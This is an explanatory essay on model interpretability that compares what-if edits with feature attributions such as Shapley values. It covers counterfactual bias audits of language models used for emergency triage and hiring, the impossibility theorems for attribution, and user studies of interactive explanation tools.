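*EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) applied the method to language models that judge how urgently a patient needs care. American emergency departments commonly rate patients from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (can wait). Young and Matthews turned records of real visits to a Boston hospital into short descriptions of the patient's age, sex, complaint, vital signs and medication and, because the records contained no names, added a first name typical of the patient's sex and race.

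For 9,346 descriptions, the researchers made a second version with the other sex and a new name from the same racial group. They left out cases such as pregnancy and prostate complaints, where a swap would make no medical sense. Five language models then rated both versions.

The share of pairs in which the rating changed ranged from 9.9% for GPT-4.1-Nano to 43.8% for Nemotron-3-Super. DeepSeek-V3.1 changed its rating in 12.0% of pairs, and it gave the female copy the less urgent rating 2.15 times as often as the male copy. For Gemini-3-Flash, this ratio was 1.34. The other three models gave the less urgent rating to the female and male copies about equally often.

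Language models can answer differently when given the same text twice, so some of these changes may have nothing to do with sex. Young and Matthews had decided in advance to treat a change rate of up to 5% as random variation. They ran 500 descriptions through Gemini twice, and only 0.4% of the ratings changed. They did not repeat this check on the other models, but another part of their audit suggests that 5% was far too low for some of them. In that part, they removed the name, age and sex from every description and made the pronouns neutral. The two copies in each pair should then have been identical, yet Nemotron's ratings still differed in 63.5% of pairs and DeepSeek's in 11.9%.

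Nemotron's 43.8% is therefore very weak evidence that it responds to sex. The number of changes is also weak evidence for DeepSeek, but their direction is much better evidence, because random variation should affect male and female copies equally. DeepSeek's ratio fell from 2.15 to 1.00 once the identifying details were gone.

### From "the output changed" to "the model uses gender"

Microsoft's *Counterfactuals analysis and what-if*, a guide to its own what-if software, recommends changing attributes such as gender and ethnicity and observing whether predictions change. It is tempting to reason that only the gender changed, the output changed, and so the model uses gender. That inference needs three premises:

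1. The output changed because of the edit, and would not have changed if the user had simply run the model again.
2. The edit changed nothing else to which the model might respond.
3. The model responded to the word as a sign of gender, so it would respond similarly to other signs.

Anyone who concludes that the model is *wrong* to use gender also needs a fourth, that both texts have the same correct answer.

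Running the same text several times is enough to check for random variation, but it is much harder to make sure that a swap changes only what was intended. A new name has different letters, may be rarer, and may suggest a different age, race or social class. Kong (2026), in *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval*, tested a search model that scores professional profiles against queries such as "Who is an experienced doctor?" Swapping one person's name for another changed the score by 11.4% on average. Swapping invented strings changed it by 13.7%, and changing numerals by 1.5%. Kong tested only five pairs of each kind, so the figures are rough. But if swapping meaningless strings can change the score as much as swapping names, a change in score after a name swap isn't enough to show that the model is responding to gender or race.

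Besides changing Emily to Greg, the user can change Emily to Sarah as a control. If both swaps move the score equally, the Greg swap is no evidence that gender matters.

Young and Matthews tried to separate the effect of the name from that of the stated sex by changing only the sex, which produced patients such as "Keisha, 59-year-old male". DeepSeek still gave the female copies less urgent ratings more often, at a ratio of 1.57. Gemini's ratio fell to 1.00, so its tendency appeared only when the name and the sex changed together. But changing only the sex also created an unusual mismatch between name and sex, which the full swap had avoided, and Gemini may have been responding to that as well.

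A model may also respond to a particular word rather than to gender as such. Gautam and colleagues listed the occupations for which each pronoun misled SpanBERT, a language model. If the model relied on one general notion of gender, the list for "she" should resemble the list for "her" as an object. The two lists had no occupations in common in either size of the model. The smaller model also tended to link "them" to managers but to avoid linking "their" to managers. The sets of sentences are small, but the results suggest that some of what looks like gender bias is tied to individual word forms. Users who want to draw a conclusion about gender should therefore test several different signs of it.

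Whether both texts have the same correct answer depends on the task. In the Winogender sentences, human readers confirmed that they do. In medicine, the same symptoms can call for different levels of concern in men and women, so a changed rating isn't necessarily an error.

### When the output does not change

An unchanged output is even weaker evidence that the model ignores gender. Suppose a user changes Emily to Greg on a résumé that also mentions attending a women's college and captaining a women's hockey team. The model may infer the applicant's sex from either of these and give the same score as before. Similarly, for the applicant with both a guarantor and savings, removing one made no difference because the other was enough.

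Models can pick up such clues. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a study of nine language models in which résumés stripped of identifying details still revealed applicants' demographic identity. It also cites a study by Tonneau and colleagues, who used 14.8 million prompts and found that different cues for the same group had only partly overlapping effects on models' responses. An audit that uses only names can therefore miss a bias that dialect or hobbies would reveal.

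An average can also hide individual responses. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 language models 24,024 pairs of job applications that differed only in whether the name was typical of Black or White Americans. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points, while every later model showed either no significant gap or a preference for Black names. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted only the White-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443. Its decisions differed in 1,396 pairs, but the gap reflects only the net difference of 510 and would have been zero if the 1,396 had split evenly.

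One response is to look for every clue. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) describes a procedure where a language model marks signs of gender in an application, including email addresses and social media handles. A second pass looks for any it missed, and the researchers then produce male, female and neutral versions. It still isn't obvious what should replace the women's college, because a mixed college may have a different reputation and the model could respond to that.

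### Whether sex or race can change on its own

The trouble with the college points to a deeper objection. The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann argued in 2019 that it makes little sense to imagine changing a person's race while everything else about them stays the same. On this view, race is a social category defined partly by how it affects where people live, which schools they attend and how others treat them, so holding those things fixed while "switching" race removes much of what race is. Lily Hu and Kohler-Hausmann later made a similar argument about sex in machine learning. They objected to treating sex as a separate cause of things like a student's choice of subject, because some of those supposed effects help make up the category.

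Neither way of editing the résumé clearly produces "the same applicant, but male". If the edit keeps the women's hockey team, the text describes a man who was on a women's team, which would be very unusual. Removing the team changes the applicant's history as well as their sex.

Garg and colleagues reply that they change words in a text, not anyone's identity. A model produces an output for any text, so we can check whether replacing "female" with "male" changes that output without first settling what sex is. Gautam and colleagues similarly urge researchers to distinguish bias about pronouns from bias about social gender.

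The reply succeeds, but it limits what the test can establish. Young and Matthews have good evidence that DeepSeek tends to give less urgent ratings to descriptions containing "female" and a woman's name. This doesn't show whether it serves real women worse than real men, because their records differ in more than those words. When they compared DeepSeek's ratings with actual hospital admissions, the admission rates of men and women with the same rating differed by at most 1.3 percentage points. A hospital could reasonably be reassured by that comparison and still object to a model that rates two otherwise identical descriptions differently.

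## What these questions can ask that a list of important features cannot answer

A user can ask a what-if question about any edit they can write down. A loan officer can raise the applicant's income by £100 or by £100,000, lower the debts at the same time, or replace the whole employment history. In a text, the user can add a new sentence, whereas a feature attribution only scores the words already present. The answer is the model's own output for the edited input, not an approximation.

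Feature attributions can't match this range because they contain so few numbers. The census model that Wexler and colleagues used has 14 features. If each could take ten values, there would be 100 trillion possible inputs, and a flexible enough model could give each a different score. The attribution for one person is only 14 numbers, which can't determine the answer to every question about those inputs. It leaves open even some simple questions, such as whether raising a feature would raise the score.

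### Same attribution, opposite responses

Many attributions are Shapley values, which come from a game-theory method for dividing a payout among players. *Shapley Values*, another chapter of Molnar's textbook, explains them with a model that predicts apartment prices. The model predicts €300,000 for one apartment, and its average prediction is €310,000. The attributions might be +€30,000 for a nearby park, +€10,000 for the floor area, nothing for being on the second floor and −€50,000 for a ban on cats. They add up to −€10,000, the difference between this prediction and the average.

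To calculate the figure for the cat ban, a program draws another apartment at random from the data and gives it this apartment's features one at a time, in a random order. It records how much the predicted price changes when it adds the cat ban. In the chapter's illustration, the park and the floor area are already in place, and adding the ban lowers the predicted price from €320,000 to €310,000. The Shapley value is the average of these changes over all the orders and many random apartments.

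If a model has only one feature, there is only one order, and the Shapley value is simply the prediction for this input minus the average prediction. Suppose the feature takes the values 0, 1 and 2 equally often, and the input has the value 1. Here are two models:

| | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Output at 2 | Average output | Attribution at 1 | Response to raising 1 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
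| Model A | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 | +1 | −3 |
| Model B | −1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | +1 | +1 |

Both models make the same prediction for this input and give the feature the same attribution. But raising the feature to 2 lowers model A's output by 3 and raises model B's by 1. Lowering it to 0 leaves A's output unchanged and lowers B's by 4. The same can happen when a model has many features. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, note that if a model adds up a separate function of each feature, a feature's Shapley value is its function's value for this input minus the function's average.

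The attribution in this example is the average response with its sign reversed. Setting the feature to 0, 1 and 2 gives responses of 0, 0 and −3 in model A, and −4, 0 and +1 in model B. Both sets average −1, so the attribution is +1 in both models, and the averaging has removed the information about which edit produces which response.

With more features, the averaging also covers changes to the rest of the input. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) point out in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that changing one feature of the actual input is only one kind of comparison that goes into its Shapley value. With 14 features, comparisons of this kind get one fourteenth of the weight. In all the others, at least one of the remaining features has a value from another person's record.

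Kumar and colleagues give an example where a natural reading of the attribution is wrong. A model scores people by the formula 2 − (x − 1)², where x has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across the population, so the average score is 0. Someone with x = 1 scores 2, which gives x an attribution of +2. This is the highest score the formula can give, so any change to x would lower it. But from the attribution, this person might conclude that their above-average x helped and that a higher one would help more.

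They also consider a model that multiplies its features together, where the features are independent and each averages zero. All the features then get the same attribution, whatever their values. If two features have values of 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each gets an attribution of 0.5. Adding 1 to the first feature raises the output by 0.1, but adding 1 to the second raises it by 10.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

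*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that such failures affect the class of methods whose attributions are both complete and linear. Attributions are complete if they add up to the difference between the prediction and the average or baseline prediction. They are linear if, when one model is the sum of two others, its attributions are the sums of theirs. SHAP, a popular method for estimating Shapley values, has both properties. So does Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's slopes along a path from a baseline input to the actual one.

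Suppose someone has the attributions for an input and wants to infer whether raising a feature would raise or lower the score. They might assume that a positive attribution means the score will rise, or they might use a more sophisticated rule. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for moderately flexible models, a class that easily includes neural networks, inferences from these attributions can fail to beat random guessing. They extend the result to recourse, which means working out what a person should change to get a better outcome, and to detecting whether a model relies on a spurious feature, such as the grass behind a cow.

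The three-value example shows how this can happen. If a model outputs 3 at the value 1, and its outputs at 0 and 2 add up to 3, the attribution is +1. The output at 2, which determines how the model responds to raising the feature, can therefore be anything, as long as the output at 0 is adjusted to keep the sum at 3. Flexible models allow this because their behaviour far from an input can offset their behaviour close to it.

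For a linear model, a feature's attribution does show how the prediction changes with that feature. The attribution is the feature's weight multiplied by the difference between this input's value and the average value. If a linear model attributes +€10,000 to an area of 50 m² and the average apartment has 40 m², each extra square metre must add €1,000. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) stresses that Bilodeau and colleagues assume complex functions, but proves that attributions to single features also fail on some extremely simple functions when the features in a group are correlated. It recommends attributing the prediction to groups of features instead.

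The theorems don't cover methods that lack completeness, such as the gradient, which is the slope of the score at the input. The gradient correctly predicts the direction of the response to a small enough edit. But the officer wants to know the effect of an extra £10,000, and the slope at £30,000 may not predict that well. Günther and colleagues give the example of a decision tree, whose score changes only at its cut points, so its slope is zero for almost every input, even if a slightly larger edit would change the score completely.

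Bilodeau and colleagues recommend first defining the question and then running the model repeatedly to answer it, which is in effect automated what-if exploration. The officer might ask whether this applicant's score would be higher at every income between £35,000 and £45,000. A program could draw many incomes from that range, run the model on each and count the exceptions. This would be tedious by hand but is easy for a computer if running the model takes little compute.

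### A feature can matter to the score and not to the decision

Attributions usually explain a score, but the applicant wants to know about the decision. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, show how different the two can be. In their first example, a system looks at three pieces of evidence, F₁, F₂ and F₃, each of which is 1 if present and 0 if absent. The score is

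F₁ + F₂ + 10·F₁·F₃ + 10·F₂·F₃

and the system says yes if this is at least 1. When all three are present, the score is 22 and the Shapley values are 6, 6 and 10, so F₃ looks the most important. Taking it away reduces the score to 2, and the answer is still yes. In fact, F₃ never affects the decision, because it adds to the score only when F₁ or F₂ has already secured a yes.

One could calculate Shapley values for the decision itself, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. F₃ then correctly gets 0, and F₁ and F₂ each get 0.5. But Fernández-Loría and colleagues found two other rules that give the same numbers when all three pieces of evidence are present.

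| The system says yes if | Attributions to F₁, F₂, F₃ | Smallest removals that change the decision |
|---|---|---|
| F₁ or F₂ is present | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | F₁ and F₂ together |
| F₁ and F₂ are both present | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | F₁ alone, or F₂ alone |
| F₃ is present along with both F₁ and F₂, or F₃ is absent and exactly one of F₁ and F₂ is present | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | Any one of the three |

Under the last rule, removing F₃ changes a yes to a no, even though F₃'s attribution is zero. The attribution is zero because adding F₃ changes a no to a yes in some orders and a yes to a no in others, and these effects cancel out, much as opposite response curves do in partial dependence.

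They found the same problem in real lending data. They trained a logistic regression, a simple kind of model, to predict default on 71,938 loans from the lending platform Lending Club, and simulated a lender that refuses anyone with a predicted risk above 20%. Two refused applicants had similar attributions, and loan size was the most important feature for both. The researchers then replaced features with their average values and listed every minimal set of replacements that would lead to approval. The first applicant had six such sets and the second had 15, but only one set, a smaller loan, was on both lists. Raising income to the average would have been enough for the second applicant but not for the first.

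At the original threshold, either a smaller loan or a higher income was enough for the second applicant to be approved. A stricter lender, with a threshold 2.5 percentage points lower, would have required both. When the researchers limited the attributions to those two features, each got 0.5 at either threshold.

SHAP's list of important features can also change from one run to the next. Exact Shapley values take too long to compute when there are many features, so SHAP samples some of the combinations. Fernández-Loría and colleagues trained a model to predict who was over 50 from which of 10,822 Facebook pages they had liked. For a 34-year-old user whom the model would have targeted with an advertisement for older people, they ran SHAP five times and listed the three most important pages each time. Only Paul McCartney's page was on all five lists. The top pages became stable once SHAP took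 eight times as many samples. Removing the McCartney page and running the model again is quicker, gives the same answer every time, and shows that the user wouldn't have been targeted without that page.

Fernández-Loría and colleagues say they do not mean this as a criticism of SHAP, which its designers built to explain predictions. They are defending counterfactual explanations rather than edits that a user thinks up, but their argument supports both, because each explanation they list is an edit whose effect they checked by running the system.

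### What attributions do better

Averaging has advantages too. Kumar and colleagues describe Shapley values as an explanation of why the model made this prediction *rather than the average one*. An officer who wants that explanation gets a single chart that summarizes many runs of the model, without having to think of a question first. With what-if exploration, the officer learns nothing until they choose an edit, and choosing well can be hard. Theorems about attributions also can't settle whether people learn more from exact answers than from a ranked list, which is an empirical question.

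Attributions can show that a feature matters even when changing it alone has no effect. For the applicant with both a guarantor and enough savings, removing just one of them changed nothing. If most other applicants have neither, Shapley values for the decision would give both features substantial and equal credit. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) explains that edits that reverse a decision test whether a feature was a necessary cause of it, while most attributions focus on whether the feature was a sufficient one. The guarantor was sufficient for approval but not necessary, because the savings were also enough.

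A set of attributions can also contain much more information than a single attribution. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, prove that Shapley values recover the separate functions in a model that adds up one function per feature, and that an extended version does the same for models with interactions. In model A, the attributions at 0, 1 and 2 are +1, +1 and −2. The difference between the last two, −3, is the response to raising the feature from 1 to 2. If a model is additive, an analyst who plots a feature's attributions for many records therefore gets its response curve, shifted up or down.

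Attributions can also help someone decide which input to edit first. Income had an attribution of −0.14 for the rejected applicant and debt had −0.08, so an officer with no better idea could try raising income first and run the model again to see whether it helps. Molnar's chapter similarly recommends pairing Shapley values with response curves, because the values alone don't show how earning €300 more a year would change someone's credit score.

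Some researchers have adapted attributions for this purpose. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) compares the input with similar cases that got the desired outcome instead of with the average case. The resulting numbers are a better guide to useful changes, but users still need to be told in which direction to change each feature. *Joint Distribution-Informed Shapley Values for Sparse Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) uses a modified Shapley value to choose which of a search procedure's proposed edits to keep. Across four data sets and twelve models, the method achieved the same effects with 26–45% of the original edits. Ordinary attributions can lead people to make counterproductive changes, according to the same paper.

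### One exact answer is not a rule

The officer learns that the applicant would score 0.51 at an income of £45,000. This answer is exact, but it applies only to that one edited application. It doesn't guarantee approval at £45,500, because an irregular model's score could drop there.

Günther and colleagues, who study this problem for explanations in general, call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other inputs that the original prediction left open. By this standard, Shapley values are uninformative when the model could be a decision tree of any depth. So is a counterfactual explanation that only reports one input with a different outcome, which is the same evidence a user gets from an edit that reverses a decision. Any finite number of these explanations is still uninformative, because a flexible enough model can fit all of them and still predict anything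 on other inputs.

Knowing something about the model changes this. Suppose the bank can guarantee that, with everything else fixed, the score never moves by more than 0.01 for each £1,000 of income. A score of 0.51 at £45,000 then proves that the model would approve this applicant at every income from £44,000 to £46,000. The officer needs the score as well as the decision, because an approval alone doesn't show how far the applicant is from the threshold. A limit on a tree's depth can also make explanations, including Shapley values, informative.

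The standard is strict because it counts only what a user can conclude with certainty. Günther and colleagues accept that explanations failing this standard can still be useful for exploring data or debugging code, where people can treat a pattern as a lead and check it another way.

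## Whether people understand a model better after trying edits

The answer to a what-if question is exact, but it helps only if people learn from it. Several research groups have tested whether they do. In some experiments, participants made the edits themselves. In others, they read explanations that a program had prepared, so those results are at best indirect evidence about what-if exploration.

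### Why editing ought to be intuitive

People who ask why something happened usually have an alternative in mind. An applicant who asks why the bank refused a loan wants to know why it refused *rather than approved*. *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) cites the psychologist Ruth Byrne and the computer scientist Tim Miller for the view that contrastive explanations are intuitive because they resemble everyday reasoning. An edit produces this kind of contrast, for example between two loan applications that differ only in income.

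Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, add an argument that draws on accounts of explanation as conversation. The psychologist Tania Lombrozo describes an explanation as a by-product of an exchange between the person explaining and the person being told, and Miller also sees explaining as conversational. A loan officer who is puzzled by one response can try another edit, which a printed chart doesn't allow.

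Editing also requires very little knowledge of statistics. A response of +0.09 is just one score minus another, whereas an officer can make sense of an attribution of −0.14 for income only if they know about the averaging behind it. The effect of an edit appears immediately, and the officer knows what caused it because they made the change.

These are good reasons to expect people to find the method easy, but weaker reasons to expect them to learn how the model works. Byrne and Miller's argument is about complete explanations given to people, whereas someone making their own edits has to think of a contrast worth trying. An officer can also understand what happened to one application and still be wrong about the next.

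### An admissions model with fifteen attributes

The most direct test is in *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2019). The researchers recruited 202 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and kept the 199 who passed an attention check. About 70% of these said they knew little or nothing about algorithms. The study used a linear model that sorted applicants to an American master's programme into four categories, from strong reject to strong accept. The researchers had trained it on 100 artificial student profiles that two of them had graded by hand.

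Each profile had fifteen attributes, including test scores and grades. Participants were randomly assigned to one of five versions of a web page:

- a control page that only listed the attributes;
- a static "black-box" page, on which they could browse 20 profiles and see the model's decision on each;
- an interactive black-box page, on which they could change any attribute and see the new decision;
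- static and interactive "white-box" pages, which added a bar chart of how the weighted attributes added up to the decision.

They then took a 12-question quiz, with a bonus for correct answers. Cheng and colleagues hid the names of some attributes because people could otherwise answer some questions correctly without having learned anything from the page. Most would guess, for example, that better grades improve an applicant's chances. Three questions asked about the unnamed attributes, such as what effect raising "Unnamed Attribute 1" from 40 to 70 would have. Four asked which of several changes would help an applicant most, and five asked what the model would predict for whole profiles.

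The averages below follow from the regression results that Cheng and colleagues report.

| Version | Correct answers (of 12) | Self-rated understanding (1–7) | Minutes spent | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 4.6 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.5 |
| Black-box, static | 5.2 | 5.0 | 5.9 | 4.5 |
| White-box, static | 6.0 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 4.7 |
| Black-box, interactive | 6.9 | 5.3 | 10.0 | 4.7 |
| White-box, interactive | 7.5 | 5.4 | 11.9 | 4.5 |

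Cheng and colleagues report that people using the interactive versions answered 2.06 more questions correctly than those using the static ones and took 4.75 minutes longer. Both figures are slightly too high, and they match the other results only if the control group was counted together with the static black-box group. When each interactive version is compared with its static counterpart, the ability to edit added about 1.8 correct answers without the bar chart and 1.5 with it, and took a little over four extra minutes either way. That is still a substantial gain, since the control group got fewer than five answers right. Cheng and colleagues also write that all four versions improved significantly on the control, but the static black-box version's gain of half an answer was not statistically significant.

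People who could edit the inputs but saw nothing of the model's workings got about one more answer right than people who saw the bar chart but couldn't edit. This is striking because the chart showed the effects of the model's weights, and a linear model consists of little else. The chart raised scores but didn't make people feel they understood more. Cheng and colleagues suggest that seeing the model's complexity may have made people underrate what they had learned.

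Trust hardly differed between the five groups. Some participants said they disliked the idea of a machine making such decisions, however it worked. One complained that the unnamed attributes carried a lot of weight. A person could discover this by editing, and it is a sensible reason for distrust, so understanding a model better need not make people trust it more.

It is less clear how much of the gain came from editing itself, because participants could take as long as they liked. Compared with the control group, users of every version averaged 0.4 to 0.5 more correct answers for each extra minute they spent. Editing may therefore have helped mainly by keeping people at the task longer. However, with only five group averages, the pattern could be a coincidence, and people may have spent longer *because* they were learning. A fairer comparison would give everyone the same amount of time.

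The quiz also suited the interactive groups, because seven of its 12 questions asked what would happen if an attribute changed, which those participants had been practising. Cheng and colleagues describe the recorded time as time spent using the interfaces to answer the questions, which suggests that the page stayed open during the quiz. If so, some people could have entered the change in question and read off the answer. The tool would have helped them answer, but they would not necessarily have learned how the model works.

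A linear model is also the easiest kind to learn about by trying edits. Raising an applicant's test score by ten points always changes the model's underlying score by the same amount, so what people learn from one applicant holds for all of them. In a model with interactions, such as the lending rule that required both a high income and a low debt, the same edit can change the prediction for one applicant but not for another.

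Participants saw only four categories, so many edits must have produced no visible change. At a design workshop before the experiment, one person couldn't tell whether the tool had registered an edit. The team added a loading animation and made the page refresh the decision after every edit, even when the decision stayed the same.

### Three tasks in which people had to decide

Liu and colleagues asked whether editing helps people make better decisions. They used three tasks, each with a linear model:

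- predicting whether a defendant released before trial would be rearrested or fail to appear in court, from seven features;
- predicting whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, also from seven features;
- working out from a short online biography whether someone was a psychologist, physician, surgeon, teacher or professor.

Each participant judged 20 cases, ten that resembled the model's training data and ten that did not. In the pretrial task, for example, the model was trained only on defendants aged 25 or over, and the unfamiliar cases involved younger defendants. Liu and colleagues thought people might judge the unfamiliar cases better than the model would. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for people without help and for the model on the same cases.

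| Task | People, familiar cases | Model, familiar cases | People, unfamiliar cases | Model, unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial violation | 60.9 | 68.4 | 55.9 | 55.0 |
| Reoffending | 60.0 | 65.5 | 54.5 | 56.1 |
| Profession | 63.5 | 84.1 | 68.4 | 76.6 |

Static help showed the model's prediction and coloured the features or words that most influenced it. Interactive help also let people change a defendant's details with sliders and menus, or delete words from a biography, and see the new prediction. Participants could get help while training on a few examples, while making their decisions, or both. The six conditions were no help, static training only, static help throughout, interactive training only, interactive training followed by static help, and interactive help throughout. Each task had 1,296 participants, 216 per condition.

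In the two tasks about defendants, no condition led to significantly more accurate decisions than any other, including the condition with no help. In the biography task, help during the decisions improved accuracy, but interactive help was no better than static help. Editing did not make people significantly less likely to agree with the model when it was wrong. In the pretrial task, people with interactive help throughout agreed with the model's wrong predictions more than any other group, though not significantly more than people with static help throughout.

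People nevertheless liked being able to edit. In both tasks about defendants, those with interactive help throughout were significantly more likely to call the assistance useful than those with static help throughout. Participants in the interactive conditions also spent longer on the work, about 12 minutes compared with about seven for the rest. A product team that only asked for users' opinions would have concluded that the interactive version was better.

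Liu and colleagues also worry that editing may reinforce people's biases. After the two tasks about defendants, they asked participants which three features had most influenced their own predictions. In the pretrial task, people who had used interactive help named age and type of offence more often, and prior convictions less often, than those with static help. In the reoffending task, they named race and sex more often and the seriousness of the charge less often. People who see a slider for race may be tempted to try it, and a feature they have just changed may then seem important.

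This evidence is suggestive at best. Race was among the three features most strongly correlated with reoffending in that data set, so participants may have named it partly because of what they had learned about the data, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. The interactive version also included a table of feature weights, and either the table or the edits could have drawn attention to race. Participants who had interactive help throughout were wrong more often when they overruled the model than those who had it only during training, but the difference was not statistically significant.

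### Predicting the model and predicting the world

Cheng's participants were scored on predicting what the model would do, while Liu's were scored on predicting what a defendant had actually done or what a person's profession was. Someone can be good at the first task and bad at the second. Both experiments used linear models, so model complexity probably doesn't explain the difference in results.

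In a pilot study that Liu and colleagues ran with 15 people, the pretrial model treated a violent offence as a sign that a defendant would *not* violate the terms of release. One participant thought it should be the other way around. Anyone who tries a few edits can find this pattern and then predict the model's behaviour correctly, but the edits don't show whether the pattern is true of defendants. Liu and colleagues suggest that it might be, because people facing serious charges have more to lose by misbehaving. Participants tended to overrule the model when its explanation went against their intuitions, so learning how it worked could have given them a bad reason to disagree with it.

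Overruling a model that is usually right is also risky. In the pretrial task, the model was right in about 68% of familiar cases. Someone who overruled it in 20 of 100 such cases, chosen at random, would on average correct about six mistakes and introduce about 14 new ones. In a yes-or-no task, overruling improves accuracy only if the person is right more than half the time when they do it. So they have to recognise the model's mistakes, and a what-if edit provides no direct evidence of those because an edited defendant has no real outcome.

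Understanding the model should help a person who has relevant knowledge that the model lacks. The researcher who used the What-If Tool to find a bug knew that a certain feature should matter, so a flat response curve for that feature suggested a problem. Few people recruited online have comparable knowledge of pretrial release. Judges might do better, but neither experiment tested them.

Liu and colleagues did not quiz participants on what the model would do, so their study can't show whether participants understood the models better and still decided no better, or gained no understanding from the edits. Some people in the pilot barely touched the controls or were unsure what to do with them. The two experiments do show that a gain on a quiz about the model can't be assumed to carry over into decisions.

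### Feeling that one understands

In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil found that people overrate how well they understand everyday devices, and lower their ratings once they have to explain how the devices work. They called this the illusion of explanatory depth. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, tested whether explanations of a model produce the same illusion.

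Participants played private lenders on a fictional loan platform. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, predicted each borrower's risk of default from seven features. Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests, with red and blue shading to show how much each feature had raised or lowered the predicted risk. The shading came from Shapley values, so the study mainly tested ready-made explanations. But participants could also do what-if exploration by entering their own loan request and seeing the prediction.

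A moderator supervised 40 participants by video, and another 107 took part online without supervision. After exploring the table, they wrote an explanation of how the model worked, answered eight questions about its predictions, and saw how they had done. After each step, they rated their understanding on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant knowing roughly which features mattered most, and 7 meant also knowing the effects of particular values and possible interactions between them.

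| Average self-rating after | Supervised | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing predictions without explanations | not asked | 4.33 |
| Exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing an explanation | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Answering the questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

On average, the supervised group got 2.85 of the eight questions right and the online group got 2.66, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. Participants had therefore learned something, but much less than many of them believed. By the end, 63% of the supervised group and 72% of the online group rated their understanding lower than they had after exploring. The online group ended up less confident than it had been before seeing any explanations.

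The supervised participants became less confident as soon as they had to write an explanation, while the online participants stayed confident until they saw their results. The supervised group had explored for 9.8 minutes on average, compared with 3.8 minutes for the online group. Chromik and colleagues think the online group relied more on quick impressions and did not notice how incomplete their understanding was.

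The experiment can't show whether editing reduced or worsened the illusion, because everyone had both the shading and the simulator. Six of the supervised participants thought aloud, and their comments give some idea of how people use edits. They typically noticed a request with an unusual pattern of shading, copied it into the simulator and changed one value at a time. They all realised that features interacted, but often misjudged how much. Some expected increases in a feature, such as the number of dependents, to keep moving the prediction in the same direction, and called the model illogical when they didn't.

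A short quiz seems an easy remedy. Most participants in both groups agreed that the procedure had helped them judge their own understanding. A what-if tool could similarly ask users to predict each response before showing it.

Technical training may not remove the problem. In *Gamut*, Hohman, Head and colleagues (2019) watched 12 professional data scientists use an interactive tool for examining models of house prices, heart disease and other outcomes. Each session lasted 90 minutes. Participants wrote down their own hypotheses about a model, then used the tool to test them and to answer about ten prepared questions. They could move along a feature's curve and see the prediction for a given house or patient at each value.

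Every participant answered the questions, and most asked what-if questions often, sometimes to check how sensitive the model was to a feature. When asked about interactivity, participants could not imagine answering the questions without it, even though people usually studied such models by leafing through printed charts. But participants were also "eager to rationalize explanations without first questioning" whether the explanations were correct, and a data scientist can usually think of a story that makes sense of a surprising curve.

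The study had no control group, so it can't show that the tool improved anyone's understanding. It also used generalized additive models, which add up a separate curve for each feature, so in a house-price model of this kind, going from one bathroom to two changes the predicted price by the same amount for every house. Like the admissions model, these models are close to the best case for learning from edits.

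A more recent loan experiment, *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (Sunny, 2025), also includes an interactive condition but provides little evidence about understanding. It reports average trust of 4.22 out of 5 among people who could query the model, compared with 2.98 among those who got no explanation. This appears to conflict with Cheng's finding that trust didn't change, but it is very weak evidence against an experiment with 199 people. Sunny's study had only 15 participants across four conditions, or about four in each, and the paper says in one place that participants judged five loans and in another that they judged 15. Sunny also reports that participants were more accepting of a deliberately flawed model if they could interpret or challenge it. If that holds up in a larger sample, it would be a reason to worry about interactive explanations.

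### Explanations prepared by a program

*Human-XAI Interaction*, Chromik and Butz's review of 91 papers, distinguishes interfaces that present a single finished explanation from those that let users explore a model's behaviour. Experiments on the first kind are relevant here because a counterfactual explanation looks much like the result of a successful edit. But people who read a counterfactual explanation have not chosen the edit, seen any failed attempts or had to predict the result.

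Röber and colleagues ran such an experiment with 236 people on Mechanical Turk, who estimated Dutch house prices with the help of a random forest. One group saw only the model's predictions. A second also saw Shapley-based importance scores. A third saw a counterfactual explanation with a single changed value for each feature, such as a valuation €50,000 lower if the house had 95 m² of living space instead of 120. The fourth saw intervals, such as 90 to 100 m², within which the lower valuation would hold. An interval, like a stretch of a response curve, contains more information than a single edit.

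In the first part of the experiment, participants saw 20 houses with the model's predictions and estimated the true prices. All groups except the control group also saw explanations. In the second part, participants saw 20 houses without predictions or explanations and estimated both the true price and what the model would predict. In the third, they chose for each of 30 houses whether to use the model's estimate or their own.

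| Task | Result for intervals, compared with no explanation |
|---|---|
| Estimating the price with the model's prediction in view | Significantly smaller errors |
| Estimating the price without help | No significant difference |
| Predicting what the model would say | No significant difference |
| Choosing to rely on the model | Significantly more often, but not when three of the ten features were hidden |

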